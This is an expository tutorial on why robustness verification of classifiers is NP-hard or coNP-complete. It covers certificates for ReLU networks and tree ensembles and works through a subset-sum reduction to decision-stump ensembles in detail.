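# Proving robustness verification NP-hard: reductions from subset sum and 3-SAT, and what they show

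## What robustness verification asks and what an NP-hardness proof claims

Robustness verification is the problem of deciding whether a machine-learning model keeps its prediction for every input within a given distance of a given input. It matters because small changes to an input, sometimes too small for a person to notice, can make an otherwise accurate model give a wrong answer. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that detects traffic signs for an autonomous car.

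Researchers have proved that robustness verification is NP-hard for several classes of models. Roughly, no algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem quickly unless many other problems that have resisted fast algorithms for decades also have fast ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, credit Kantchelian and colleagues (2016) with the proof for ensembles of decision trees and Katz and colleagues (2017) with the proof for neural networks, and they add their own for decision stumps, the simplest trees. To prove such a result, researchers usually take a puzzle already known to be hard, such as picking numbers from a list so that they add up to a target, and build a model that an attacker can fool exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Anyone who could verify all such models quickly could then solve the puzzle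 quickly.

### Budgets and attacks

A classifier is a function $g$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, a list of $d$ numbers called features, and returns a class label. Two labels, +1 and −1, suffice for most of the hardness proofs. An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta = (\delta_1, \dots, \delta_d)$ to the input, and a budget $k$ limits the size of $\delta$, measured in a chosen norm.

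| Norm | Size of a perturbation | Size of (3, −4) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features that change | 2 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 7 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of the squared changes | 5 |
| L-infinity | largest absolute change | 4 |

L0 is not a norm, since doubling a perturbation does not double the number of nonzero entries, but researchers treat it as one. For any $p \geq 1$, the Lp norm is $\|\delta\|_p = (\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$.

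An attack on $x$ is an input $z$ with $\|z - x\|_p \leq k$ and $g(z) \neq g(x)$. The model is robust at $x$ if no attack exists. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, use a slightly stronger definition, which requires every $z$ within the budget $k$ to receive the true label of $x$. The two definitions agree on inputs that the model classifies correctly.

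Suppose a model with two features awards 3 points if $x_1 > 3$ and 4 points if $x_2 > 4$, and predicts +1 if the total is at least 5 and −1 otherwise. At the input (0, 0) the total is 0, so the prediction is −1. Neither 3 nor 4 points is enough alone, so an attack has to push both features past their thresholds. The point (3.1, 4.1) does this, and its distance from (0, 0) is 4.1 in L-infinity, about 5.14 in L2 and 7.2 in L1. With a budget of 4.5, the model is robust under L2 and L1 but not under L-infinity. Under L0 the budget is the number of features an attack may change, so the model is robust with a budget of 1 but not 2.

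*Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) poses the question as a minimisation. Let $F$ be the total minus 5, and let $y = -1$ be the correct label. The model is robust if the smallest value of $y F(x + \delta)$ within the budget is above zero. Under L-infinity with budget 4.5, the attacker collects all 7 points, so the minimum is 5 − 7 = −2. Under L2, the best move within the budget crosses only the second threshold, so the minimum is 5 − 4 = 1.

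Inputs that equal a threshold cause trouble in proofs. With an L2 budget of exactly 5, the point (3, 4) lies at distance 5 but sits on both thresholds without crossing them, so the model remains robust. If the tests were $x_1 \geq 3$ and $x_2 \geq 4$, the same point would be an attack. Papers differ on this convention. Calzavara and colleagues send an input that equals the threshold to the left leaf, while Wang and colleagues send it to the right.

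### Stumps, trees and ReLU networks

The two-feature model is an ensemble of two decision stumps. A decision stump is a decision tree with one threshold test on one feature $f$ and two leaves:

$$t(x) = a \ \text{ if } x_f \leq v, \qquad t(x) = b \ \text{ if } x_f > v.$$

A larger tree chains such tests, and each path ends in a leaf that holds a score. A tree ensemble adds the scores of its $m$ trees and predicts +1 if $t_1(x) + \dots + t_m(x) \geq \tau$ for some threshold $\tau$.

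Calzavara and colleagues work through a tree of depth 2 in which the input (9.1, 0.1) reaches a leaf with score 0.2. Adding 1 to the first feature moves the input to a leaf with score 0.3, and adding 5 to the second feature moves it to a leaf with score 0.8. An attacker who wants to raise the total must therefore choose between a small change with little effect and a larger one with a large effect. For a single tree, this choice is easy to resolve. Each leaf collects the inputs from one box-shaped region, and Wang and colleagues measure the distance from $x$ to every box, which takes time proportional to the number of leaves times the number of features. In an ensemble, the attacker combines moves across trees. Fifty stumps on fifty different features allow $2^{50}$ combinations, about $10^{15}$, which is too many to try one by one.

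A ReLU network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and, except usually in the last layer, applies $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$ to every entry. Bollig gives a small network with three hidden units that computes the larger of two numbers:

$$N(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2) - \text{ReLU}(-x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2).$$

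On (4, 1) the hidden units output 3, 1 and 0, and the sum is 4. With different weights in the same layout, Bollig obtains a network that outputs 3.049 on (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93). All three outputs are close to the maximum, but however many inputs we try, finding out how far its output can be from the maximum elsewhere requires an argument about all inputs.

Here too, the difficulty comes from the number of combinations. Each hidden unit is either off, with output 0, or on, with output $z$. If the on/off pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can verify it in polynomial time. But $n$ hidden units allow up to $2^n$ patterns.

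A network with more than two classes has one output per class and predicts the class with the largest output. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, reduce this case to a sign check by subtracting each other class's output from the original class's output and asking whether all the differences stay non-negative within the budget.

### NP, and which way a reduction runs

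Complexity theory classifies decision problems, which have yes/no answers. The class P contains those that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by a fixed polynomial in the size of the input. The class NP contains those whose yes-instances have short proofs that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. "Does an attack exist?" is a natural candidate for NP, with the attack itself as the proof. The opposite question, "is the model robust?", belongs with coNP, the class of problems whose no-instances have such proofs, which is why *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) calls its robustness problems for ReLU networks coNP-complete. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most theorists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

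A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation of instances of A into instances of B that preserves the yes/no answer. With a fast algorithm for B, one can solve A quickly by translating the instance and running the algorithm on the result. So if A is hard, B is too. To prove verification hard, one therefore translates a problem known to be hard into verification.

Translations in the other direction are also common and useful, so the two directions are easy to confuse. Several verifiers rewrite a network and its budget as an integer program and pass it to a general-purpose solver. This is a way to solve verification, but it doesn't prove verification hard, because easy problems also translate into integer programs.

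A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also lies in NP. Because reductions compose, reducing one known NP-hard problem to a new problem is enough to prove the new problem NP-hard.

### Three source problems

The subset sum problem is to decide, given positive integers and a target, whether some of the integers add up to exactly the target. With the integers 3, 5 and 6 and the target 9, the answer is yes, because 3 + 6 = 9. With the target 10, the answer is no, because the only possible sums are 0, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11 and 14.

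In 0-1 knapsack, each item has a weight and a value, and the question is whether some selection stays within a weight limit and reaches a value target. For example, if the items have weights 2, 3 and 4 and values 3, 4 and 6, and the limit is 5, the first two items reach a value of 7, but no selection within the limit reaches 8. Subset sum is the special case in which every item's value equals its weight and the limit equals the target. An attacker's problem resembles knapsack, with perturbation as the weight, change in score as the value, and the budget as the limit.

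3-SAT involves no arithmetic. Its instances are Boolean formulas made of clauses, each of which joins three literals by "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. A small instance with four variables is

$$(X_1 \vee \neg X_2 \vee \neg X_4) \wedge (\neg X_1 \vee X_3 \vee X_4) \wedge (X_2 \vee \neg X_3 \vee X_4).$$

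Setting $X_1$ and $X_4$ to true and the other two variables to false satisfies the formula. The eight clauses that contain each of three variables once, negated or not, together form a no-instance, because every assignment makes exactly one of them false.

All three problems are NP-complete, but for subset sum and knapsack this depends on measuring the input in bits, as complexity theorists do. A number $s$ takes only about $\log_2 s$ bits, so one million fits into 20. The textbook algorithm for knapsack, which Calzavara and colleagues adapt to tree ensembles, fills a table with one row per item and one column per unit of capacity, plus one extra of each. With 30 items and a capacity of one million, the table has about 31 million entries, which a laptop can fill easily. With a capacity near $2^{100}$, which has only 31 digits, the table needs more than $10^{30}$ columns. The running time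 is polynomial in the capacity but exponential in the number of bits needed to write it. Theorists call NP-hard problems with such an algorithm weakly NP-hard.

### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A complete verifier answers every instance correctly if it runs long enough. An incomplete verifier never certifies a non-robust input, but it may return "unknown" on a robust one. Szász and colleagues use "complete" somewhat differently. They call a verifier sound if the model is robust whenever the verifier returns "true", and complete if the verifier returns "true" whenever the model is robust. What most papers call a complete verifier has both properties. Under their definitions, a program that searches for attacks and reports "robust" whenever it finds none is complete, because a robust model has no attack to find. It is not sound, because the search can miss an attack that exists.

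Suppose the network for the maximum predicts +1 when its output exceeds 1.5, and take the input (0.5, 0.5) with an L-infinity budget of 0.5. Both features then range over [0, 1], so the maximum never exceeds 1 and the model is robust. Interval bound propagation, which *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes as the incomplete verifier that needs the least computation, carries these ranges through the network one operation at a time. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies in [−1, 1], so the first unit outputs at most 1. The second unit also outputs at most 1, and the third outputs 0. The upper bound on the total is therefore 2, which exceeds 1.5, so the verifier returns "unknown" even though the model is robust. The bound is loose because the method treats the first two units as independent when both depend on $x_2$.

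We can now split the range of $x_2$ at 0.5. For $x_2$ in [0, 0.5], the two units output at most 1 and 0.5. For $x_2$ in [0.5, 1], they output at most 0.5 and 1. The total is at most 1.5 in both cases, which certifies the input. Branch and bound, the usual design for complete verifiers, repeats such splits until every case is settled, but the number of cases can double with each further split.

An NP-hardness proof shows that, unless P equals NP, no complete verifier finishes in polynomial time on every instance. Hardness theorems do not rule out an incomplete verifier that settles most instances. *E-Globe* (2026), for example, presents a formally incomplete verifier and reports that it handles nearly all instances in practice.

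### The recipe for a proof

*Theory of Computation* (2025), a set of course slides, gives the standard outline for proving a problem NP-complete, which is to show that the problem is in NP and then reduce a known NP-complete problem to it. For robustness verification, this outline has six steps.

1. **State the problem.** Fix the class of models, the norm, the treatment of ties, and whether "yes" means that an attack exists or that none does.
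2. **Show membership in NP.** Find a short proof for yes-instances and a fast way to check it. NP-hardness does not need this step, but NP-completeness does.
3. **Encode the choices.** Each choice in the source problem (take this integer or leave it, make this variable true or false) becomes something that the attacker can do or refrain from doing, such as pushing one feature past a threshold. A piece of the model that imitates one element of the source problem is a gadget. The choices need not occupy separate features: *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) packs a whole truth assignment into the base-4 digits of a single input, with 1 for true and 3 for false, so that "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16.
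4. **Encode the constraint.** The budget and the model's threshold must together admit only those combinations of choices that solve the source instance. For 3-SAT, Minea (2019), in *NP-complete Problems*, names two things to enforce: every clause comes out true, and no variable is both true and false. When inputs are real numbers, the construction also has to deal with variables that are half true.
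5. **Prove both directions.** A solution of the source instance must yield an attack, and an attack must yield a solution. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* proves the two separately under the names "completeness" and "soundness", which in that setting have nothing to do with verifiers. Going from attack to solution usually takes more care, because the attacker may use any input within the budget, including ones that the designer of the gadgets never had in mind.
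6. **Check the size.** The translation must run in time polynomial in the number of bits of the source instance, and this covers the weights and thresholds as well as the number of trees or units. A construction that creates $s$ features for an integer $s$ fails the test, since $s$ can be exponentially larger than the number of bits that write it.

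## Stating the decision problem and showing that it lies in NP

A claim that robustness verification is NP-complete needs to specify the model, the type of numbers, the norm and the output property. In a common version for ReLU networks, we are given a network with rational weights, a rational input $x$ with predicted class $j$, and a rational budget $k$. The problem is to decide whether the network assigns a class other than $j$ to some input $z$ with $|z_i - x_i| \leq k$ for every feature $i$.

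Bollig writes each rational number as a binary numerator and denominator, so 1/3 has a short encoding even though its decimal expansion never ends. The attack $z$ may be any real vector, and the network computes without rounding. Deployed networks round, which can change the answer. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, cite Jia and Rinard, who attacked the floating-point implementation of a network whose exact version a verifier had certified as robust.

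Ties between classes also need a rule. Bollig's rule picks the class with the smallest index. An attack can therefore move an input out of class 2 by making output 1 equal to output 2, or by making output 3 strictly larger than output 2.

The property of the output can also vary. Besides the predicted class, *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* considers whether the output vector moves by at most a given amount, or by at most a constant times the perturbation. Its coNP-completeness results cover all three questions under L-infinity. Many papers work with a more general problem called reachability, which is to decide whether some input satisfies a given list of linear inequalities while its output satisfies another. The attack question is a special case, with one reachability instance for each wrong class.

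### "NP-complete" and "coNP-complete"

Papers often call both the question of whether an attack exists and the coNP question of whether the model is robust "NP-complete". Henzinger and colleagues, for instance, define verification as checking that a condition holds for every admissible input. They then cite Katz and colleagues (2017) for its NP-completeness, although the NP-complete problem is to find an input that violates the condition. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, avoid this mismatch by defining a verification query as a question about existence. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) uses the name ε-NET-EQUIV for the question of whether two networks differ by at least ε on some input. It proves this problem NP-complete and correctly concludes that proving the networks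 equivalent is coNP-complete.

Confusing the two questions doesn't matter for running time, because an algorithm for either one answers the other if we swap "yes" and "no". It does matter when we ask which answers have short proofs.

### Guessing the attack, or guessing the active units

To show that the attack question lies in NP, Katz and colleagues used the attacking input as the certificate. One guesses the input, runs the network on it, and checks the output. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out a gap in this argument. A certificate has to be short, and Katz and colleagues gave no bound on the number of bits that an attack might need. Such a bound needs proof, because if units could square their inputs, for example, twenty squarings in a row would turn 2 into a number with more than a million bits. Sälzer and Lange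 accepted the theorem and questioned only its proof, where they also repaired an error in the hardness half. The gap was easy to overlook. It survived in an extended version of the original paper, and *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) finds it again in a later membership proof for the approximate equivalence of networks.

Sälzer and Lange instead guess one bit for each hidden unit, which records whether the unit is active. Let $z_i$ be the weighted sum that enters unit $i$ and $y_i$ its output. If the bit is 1, they replace the equation $y_i = \text{ReLU}(z_i)$ by $z_i \geq 0$ and $y_i = z_i$. If the bit is 0, they replace it by $z_i \leq 0$ and $y_i = 0$. The result is a linear program whose solutions are exactly the attacks with this activation pattern, and checking whether it has a solution takes polynomial time. Since every attack produces some pattern, the bits are a valid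 certificate, and its length is one bit per hidden unit however long the attack itself is.

Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden units,

$$N(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$

that predicts +1 if $N \geq 3/2$ and −1 otherwise. At (0, 0) the output is 0, so the prediction is −1. With an L-infinity budget of 1, both features range over [−1, 1], and there are four patterns to consider.

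| Unit 1, unit 2 | Conditions | Output | Largest output within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | $x_1 + x_2 \leq 1$, $x_1 \leq x_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| off, on | $x_1 + x_2 \leq 1$, $x_1 \geq x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | 2, at (1, −1) |
| on, off | $x_1 + x_2 \geq 1$, $x_1 \leq x_2$ | $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | 1, at (1, 1) |
| on, on | $x_1 + x_2 \geq 1$, $x_1 \geq x_2$ | $2x_1 - 1$ | 1, when $x_1 = 1$ |

Only the pattern "off, on" reaches 3/2, so those two bits are the certificate. With a budget of 1/2, the largest output under any pattern is 1, and the model is robust. The smallest budget that allows an attack is 3/4, and the attack is then at the point (3/4, −3/4).

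With more than two classes, the certificate also includes the class that overtakes the original one. If that class has to be strictly larger, the linear program contains a strict inequality, which the standard form does not allow. *Revisiting Differential Verification* handles this by adding a variable $\delta \geq 0$. Suppose the two-unit network predicted +1 only for $N > 3/2$. We then require $N \geq 3/2 + \delta$ and maximize $\delta$. The maximum is $1/2$ with a budget of 1, so an attack exists, but it is 0 with a budget of 3/4, so none does.

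An L-infinity budget adds two inequalities per feature to the linear program. For L1, we add a variable $t_i \geq |z_i - x_i|$ for each feature, written as two linear inequalities, and require $\sum_i t_i \leq k$. An L2 budget is quadratic, and the membership proof in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* does not cover it. The attack question for L2 is still in NP because, for a fixed pattern, finding the point of a polyhedron nearest to $x$ is a convex quadratic program, which is also solvable in polynomial time.

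### What follows from the certificate

The linear program also gives the bound that Katz and colleagues needed. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use a standard theorem that a solvable linear program with rational coefficients has a solution whose length is polynomial in the length of the program. A budget bounds the set of solutions, so if the set is not empty, it has a corner. A corner solves a square system of linear equations, and Cramer's rule gives each coordinate as a ratio of two determinants. The determinant of an $n \times n$ matrix of integers no larger than $M$ is at most $(nM)^n$, which takes about $n \log_2(nM)$ bits. For $n = 100$ and $M = 1000$, that is fewer than 1,700 bits. So if an attack exists, a short one exists, and the original certificate works.

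A second corollary is that verification takes polynomial time for networks with few ReLU units. An algorithm can try every pattern instead of guessing one, which takes $2^n$ linear programs of polynomial size for $n$ units. If $n$ is bounded by a constant, so is $2^n$, and the procedure runs in polynomial time regardless of the number of inputs and the size of the weights. The running time is also polynomial if $n \le c \log_2 s$, where $s$ is the instance size and $c$ is a constant, since $2^{c \log_2 s} = s^c$. Ten units require 1,024 linear programs and twenty require about a million, but three hundred would require about $2 \times 10^{90}$. A hardness proof for ReLU networks therefore has to build networks whose number of ReLU units grows with the source instance.

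Sälzer and Lange extend the membership proof to any activation function made of finitely many linear pieces. The certificate then records which piece applies at each unit.

### One leaf per tree

In a tree ensemble, each input reaches exactly one leaf in every tree, and the list of these leaves is a certificate for an attack. To check the list, we intersect the leaves' boxes, keeping the largest lower bound and the smallest upper bound for each feature. If some feature has no values left, no input reaches all the listed leaves. Otherwise we add the leaf scores, compare the total with the threshold $\tau$, and measure how far $x$ is from the intersection. For L2, we compare squared distances to avoid square roots.

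In the earlier model of two stumps, which predicts +1 only if $x_1 > 3$ and $x_2 > 4$, the certificate for an attack on (0, 0) is the right-hand leaf of each stump. The intersection of the two leaves' boxes is at distance 4 from (0, 0) in L-infinity, 5 in L2 and 7 in L1. Because both inequalities are strict, the budget must exceed the distance in the chosen norm.

Checking the certificate needs no linear programming, because the intersection of boxes is a box. With $m$ trees of at most $L$ leaves each, there are at most $L^m$ ways to choose one leaf per tree. So, as in the bounded-ReLU corollary, verification takes polynomial time when the number of trees is fixed, even if the trees are large.

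### Why robustness has no short proof in general

If a network is robust, every activation pattern fails, and each failure is easy to prove. For example, in the "on, on" row of the table, $x_1 \leq 1$ implies $2x_1 - 1 \leq 1$, which rules out an output of 3/2. But a proof of robustness that works through the patterns has to rule out up to $2^n$ of them.

If every robust network had a proof of robustness that an algorithm could check in polynomial time, robustness would lie in NP. Because robustness is coNP-complete, NP would then equal coNP, and every unsatisfiable Boolean formula would have a short proof that no assignment satisfies it. Most theorists doubt that NP = coNP. However, assuming NP ≠ coNP is stronger than assuming P ≠ NP, because P = NP would imply NP = coNP, while NP might equal coNP even if P and NP differ.

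Some robust models can still have very short proofs. With a budget of 1/2, the two-unit network is robust because $x_1 + x_2 - 1 \leq 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 \leq 1$, so the output never exceeds 1. The argument only rules out the possibility that every robust model has a short proof, and it explains why verifiers that output proofs of robustness sometimes produce very long ones.

### Smooth activations

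Sigmoid and tanh have no linear pieces, so fixing an activation pattern no longer reduces the problem to a linear program. Even units that simply square their input can force irrational values, as in $x^2 = 2$. Since $xy = \frac{1}{2}\left((x+y)^2 - x^2 - y^2\right)$, a network of squaring units can also multiply, and so encode arbitrary polynomial equations. Deciding whether a system of such equations has a real solution is the standard complete problem for the class ∃ℝ, which contains NP and which most theorists believe is larger. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) catalogues problems related to this class and lists reachability as ∃ℝ-hard for many common non-linear activations.

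For sigmoid and tanh, nobody knows whether any algorithm solves the exact problem. Isac and colleagues prove that this question is equivalent to one Tarski raised in the 1950s, which asks whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. *Verisig* (2018) notes that reachability for sigmoid networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true.

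Allowing a small error brings the problem back to NP if the error is defined in the right way. Isac and colleagues describe the tolerant version as deciding whether the output reaches $-\varepsilon$ instead of 0. Taken literally, this only moves the threshold, and an exact comparison with $-\varepsilon$ is no easier than one with 0. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, use a promise instead. The answer must be "yes" if some output comes within $\delta$ of the forbidden region and "no" if every output stays more than $2\delta$ away, and instances in between are assumed not to occur. They prove this version NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh, GELU and many other activations. An algorithm can then compute with rounded numbers, because errors much smaller than $\delta$ cannot turn a "yes" into a "no".

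### Unknown weights and hidden triggers

The ReLU certificate also depends on which quantities are unknown. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, derives the certificate from Sontag's 1985 theorem about statements built from addition, order and quantifiers over the reals. The ReLU attack question is such a statement, with a single "there exists", because the weights multiplying the unknowns are known constants.

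If the weights are uncertain too, for example because hardware faults may flip bits in memory, the constraints become polynomial because they multiply unknown weights by unknown activations. Wurm shows that verification is then ∃ℝ-complete. This holds even for networks whose units only compute weighted sums, which can be verified in polynomial time when the weights are fixed, and even when each weight may vary only within a narrow interval.

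Adding a quantifier, by contrast, can raise the problem's complexity class. A backdoor trigger is a patch that forces a chosen class whatever the rest of the image contains, so asking whether a trigger exists means asking whether one patch works for all inputs. A guessed patch is not a sufficient certificate, because checking that it always works is itself a coNP question. When the patch entries come from a finite set of values, Wurm proves the problem complete for $\Sigma_2^P$, the class of questions of this "there exists, for all" form, one level above NP.

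### Quantised networks

A quantised network stores and computes numbers with a fixed number of bits. This makes membership in NP easier to show in one respect, because the number format limits the length of an adversarial input, so the input itself can serve as the certificate. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) treats the extreme case, in which every input is −1 or +1. The certificate is then a list of $n$ signs, and checking it takes one pass through the network.

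Henzinger and colleagues nevertheless proved a version of the problem PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, and it contains both NP and coNP. Their version uses bit-vector logic, which can refer to individual bits, to specify the output property, and it gives the bit width in binary. A width of $2^k$ then takes only about $k$ bits to write, but a single unit of that width can hold a truth table with $2^k$ rows. They attribute the extra hardness to quantisation. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, dispute this and attribute the hardness to the specification language, although according to their own classification it requires a combination of features.

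| How the instance presents the network | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already in the hardware's format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact rational weights, plus a bit width in binary | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers; PSPACE-hard for floating-point numbers in general |

Robustness under L-infinity needs only linear specifications, so the attack question for quantised networks remains in NP. However, the result for exact weights with a separate bit width depends on Alsmann and colleagues' assumption that rounding the weights to that width takes polynomial time. A width of one million is short when written in binary, but 1/3 rounded to a million binary places takes a million bits. When the weights are already in the hardware's format, the instance itself contains numbers of the full width, so this difficulty does not arise.

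The same effect appears when a network runs repeatedly on its own output, as in a control loop. Bournez and colleagues study whether a ReLU network run this way can reach a forbidden region within $T$ steps. If $T$ is written in unary, as a string of $T$ marks, the problem is NP-complete. If $T$ is written in binary, the problem is complete for NEXP, the counterpart of NP with exponentially long proofs. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable.

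## Encoding subset sum in an ensemble of decision stumps

Membership in NP limits how hard the attack question can be. Proving the question NP-hard requires a reduction, and one of the shortest turns subset sum into an ensemble of decision stumps. Calzavara and colleagues give this reduction for L1 budgets and then adapt it to other norms.

### One stump for each integer

Take positive integers $s_1, \dots, s_m$, possibly with repetitions, and a positive target $G$. The reduction outputs the following verification instance.

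- There are $m$ features and $m$ stumps. Stump $i$ tests feature $i$ and scores $s_i$ if $x_i > s_i$ and 0 otherwise.
- The ensemble predicts +1 if the total score is at least $G$, and −1 otherwise.
- Every coordinate of the input $x$ equals $\zeta = 1/(m+1)$, and the correct label is −1.
- The budget is $G$, measured in L1.

At the input, every feature is below 1, so every stump contributes 0 points and the prediction is −1. To gain $s_i$ points, the attacker has to raise feature $i$ from $\zeta$ to just above $s_i$, which uses slightly more than $s_i - \zeta$ of the perturbation budget. The points gained and the budget used are therefore nearly equal, so an attacker who needs $G$ points and has a budget of $G$ can waste almost none of it.

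The translation is fast because it only copies numbers. Each integer appears once as a threshold and once as a score, so thirty 100-bit integers produce thirty stumps with about 6,000 bits of thresholds and scores. The offset $\zeta$ adds only about $\log_2(m+1)$ bits.

### Both directions of the proof

We have to show that an attack exists exactly when some of the integers add up to $G$.

Suppose first that the integers with indices in a set $I$ add up to $G$. The attacker adds $s_i$ to feature $i$ for every $i$ in $I$ and leaves the other features unchanged. Each feature $i$ in $I$ moves from $\zeta$ to $s_i + \zeta$, which is past its threshold, so stump $i$ scores $s_i$. The total score is $G$, which is enough for the prediction +1. The perturbation has L1 size $G$, so it is within the budget.

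For the other direction, let $z$ be any attack, and let $J$ be the set of features with $z_i > s_i$. Only the stumps in $J$ score, so $\sum_{i \in J} s_i \geq G$, and $J$ is not empty because $G$ is positive. Each feature in $J$ has moved by more than $s_i - \zeta$, and any movement of the other features only adds to the cost. Therefore

$$G \;\geq\; \|z - x\|_1 \;>\; \sum_{i \in J} (s_i - \zeta) \;=\; \sum_{i \in J} s_i - |J|\,\zeta.$$

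Since $J$ has at most $m$ members, $|J|\,\zeta \leq m/(m+1) < 1$. Together with the lower bound on the score, this gives

$$G \;\leq\; \sum_{i \in J} s_i \;<\; G + 1.$$

The sum is an integer, so it equals $G$, and the integers in $J$ solve the subset sum instance.

This argument covers every attack. An attacker may lower some features, push others halfway to their thresholds or overshoot, but none of this adds to the score. The published proof by Calzavara and colleagues is a little less explicit. It gives the perturbation needed for a crossing as exactly $s_i - \zeta$, omitting the small extra amount that a strict threshold requires, and leaves the reader to construct an attack from a solution. The result still holds because the offset leaves room for the extra amount.

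The attack question for stump ensembles under L1 is therefore NP-hard, and it is NP-complete because a list of leaves is a short certificate for an attack. Calzavara and colleagues instead state that the ensemble is robust if and only if no subset adds up to $G$, which is a reduction from the complement of subset sum. *On the complexity of bounded time and precision reachability* (2016) uses subset sum to prove that a reachability problem for piecewise affine systems is NP-hard. It lists the complement as a separate problem, NOSUBSET-SUM, and notes that it is coNP-complete.

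Each feature occurs in only one stump, so the trees do not interfere with each other. Calzavara and colleagues study ensembles with this restriction, which is meant to make verification easier, but the reduction shows that verification under L1 is still NP-hard.

### The integers 3, 5 and 7

With three integers, the offset is 1/4, so the attacker starts at (0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The thresholds are 3, 5 and 7, and the attacker can cross at least one of them in seven ways.

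| Thresholds crossed | Score | Cost is just over |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.75 |
| 7 | 7 | 6.75 |
| 3, 5 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 3, 7 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 5, 7 | 12 | 11.5 |
| 3, 5, 7 | 15 | 14.25 |

For $G = 8$, the attacker needs 8 points and can change the input by at most 8 units in total. Crossing the first two thresholds earns the 8 points with a total change of just over 7.5. For example, reaching the input (3.1, 5.1, 0.25) takes a change of 2.85 + 4.85 = 7.7.

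For $G = 9$, the attacker can still cross the first two thresholds, but this scores only 8 points. The smallest perturbation that scores at least 9 crosses 3 and 7, and it exceeds the limit of 9.5. So no attack exists, which matches the fact that no subset adds up to 9. If we try every target from 1 to 15, we find attacks for 3, 5, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 15, which are exactly the sums that the three integers can make.

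The features can also take small values. If we divide the features, thresholds, offset and budget by 8, the thresholds become 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, and the whole example fits into [0, 1], a common range for image data. The budget for the target 8 becomes 1, and crossing the first two thresholds uses just over 0.9375 of it. Large integers then become thresholds with many decimal places, so the number of bits stays about the same.

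### Why the input starts slightly above zero

If the input were the origin, the reduction would fail on every yes-instance. The test $x_i > s_i$ is strict, so crossing the thresholds 3 and 5 from zero takes a total change of more than 8, which exceeds a budget of 8. For any integers, crossing the thresholds in $J$ takes a total change of more than $\sum_{i \in J} s_i$. A successful attack needs this sum to be at least $G$, so the change would always exceed the budget, and every ensemble the reduction produced would be robust.

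Under Wang and colleagues' convention for inputs that equal a threshold, the point (3, 5, 0) scores 8 with a perturbation of size exactly 8, so no offset is needed.

With strict tests, the offset reduces the perturbation needed for each crossing by $\zeta$, and too large an offset causes the opposite error. If the offset were 0.6, crossing the thresholds for 3 and 7 would take a total perturbation of just over 2.4 + 6.4 = 8.8. For $G = 9$ this is within the budget, and the score of 10 is above the decision threshold, so the ensemble has an attack although no subset adds up to 9.

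The discounts must add up to at most 1, because otherwise the attacker could reach a score of $G + 1$ with a budget of $G$. There may be as many as $m$ crossings, so any offset above 0 and up to $1/m$ works. At exactly $1/m$ the proof depends on whether the tests are strict, while $1/(m+1)$ leaves some margin.

A wrong offset can be hard to spot from examples. With an offset of 0.4, the reduction gives the right answer for the integers 3, 5 and 7 when $G = 8$ and when $G = 9$. When $G = 14$, however, crossing all three thresholds requires a perturbation of just over 13.8 and scores 15. This is a false attack, since no subset sums to 14. No fixed offset, however small, works for all instances. An offset of 0.01 works for up to 100 integers. But suppose there are 200 integers, all even, and the target is one less than their sum. The target is odd, so no subset sums to it, yet crossing every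 threshold requires a perturbation of just over the sum minus 2, which is within the budget.

We could also put the slack into the budget. If the input is the origin and the budget is $G + \frac{1}{2}$, crossing the thresholds in $J$ requires $\sum_{i \in J} s_i < G + \frac{1}{2}$. Since the sum is an integer, it is at most $G$. A solution of the subset sum instance uses exactly $G$ of the budget, and the remaining $\frac{1}{2}$ lets the attacker pass the strict tests. The slack does not depend on $m$, because the attacker receives it once instead of once per crossing.

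### The general pattern

The reduction to stump ensembles sets both the budget and the decision threshold to the target, just as *The Complexity Classes of Hamming Distance Recoverable Robust Problems* (2022) sets both the capacity and the required price to the target when it reduces subset sum to knapsack. To adapt this reduction to another model, we look for switches that the attacker can flip independently, a budget that all the switches share, and a score that has to reach a target.

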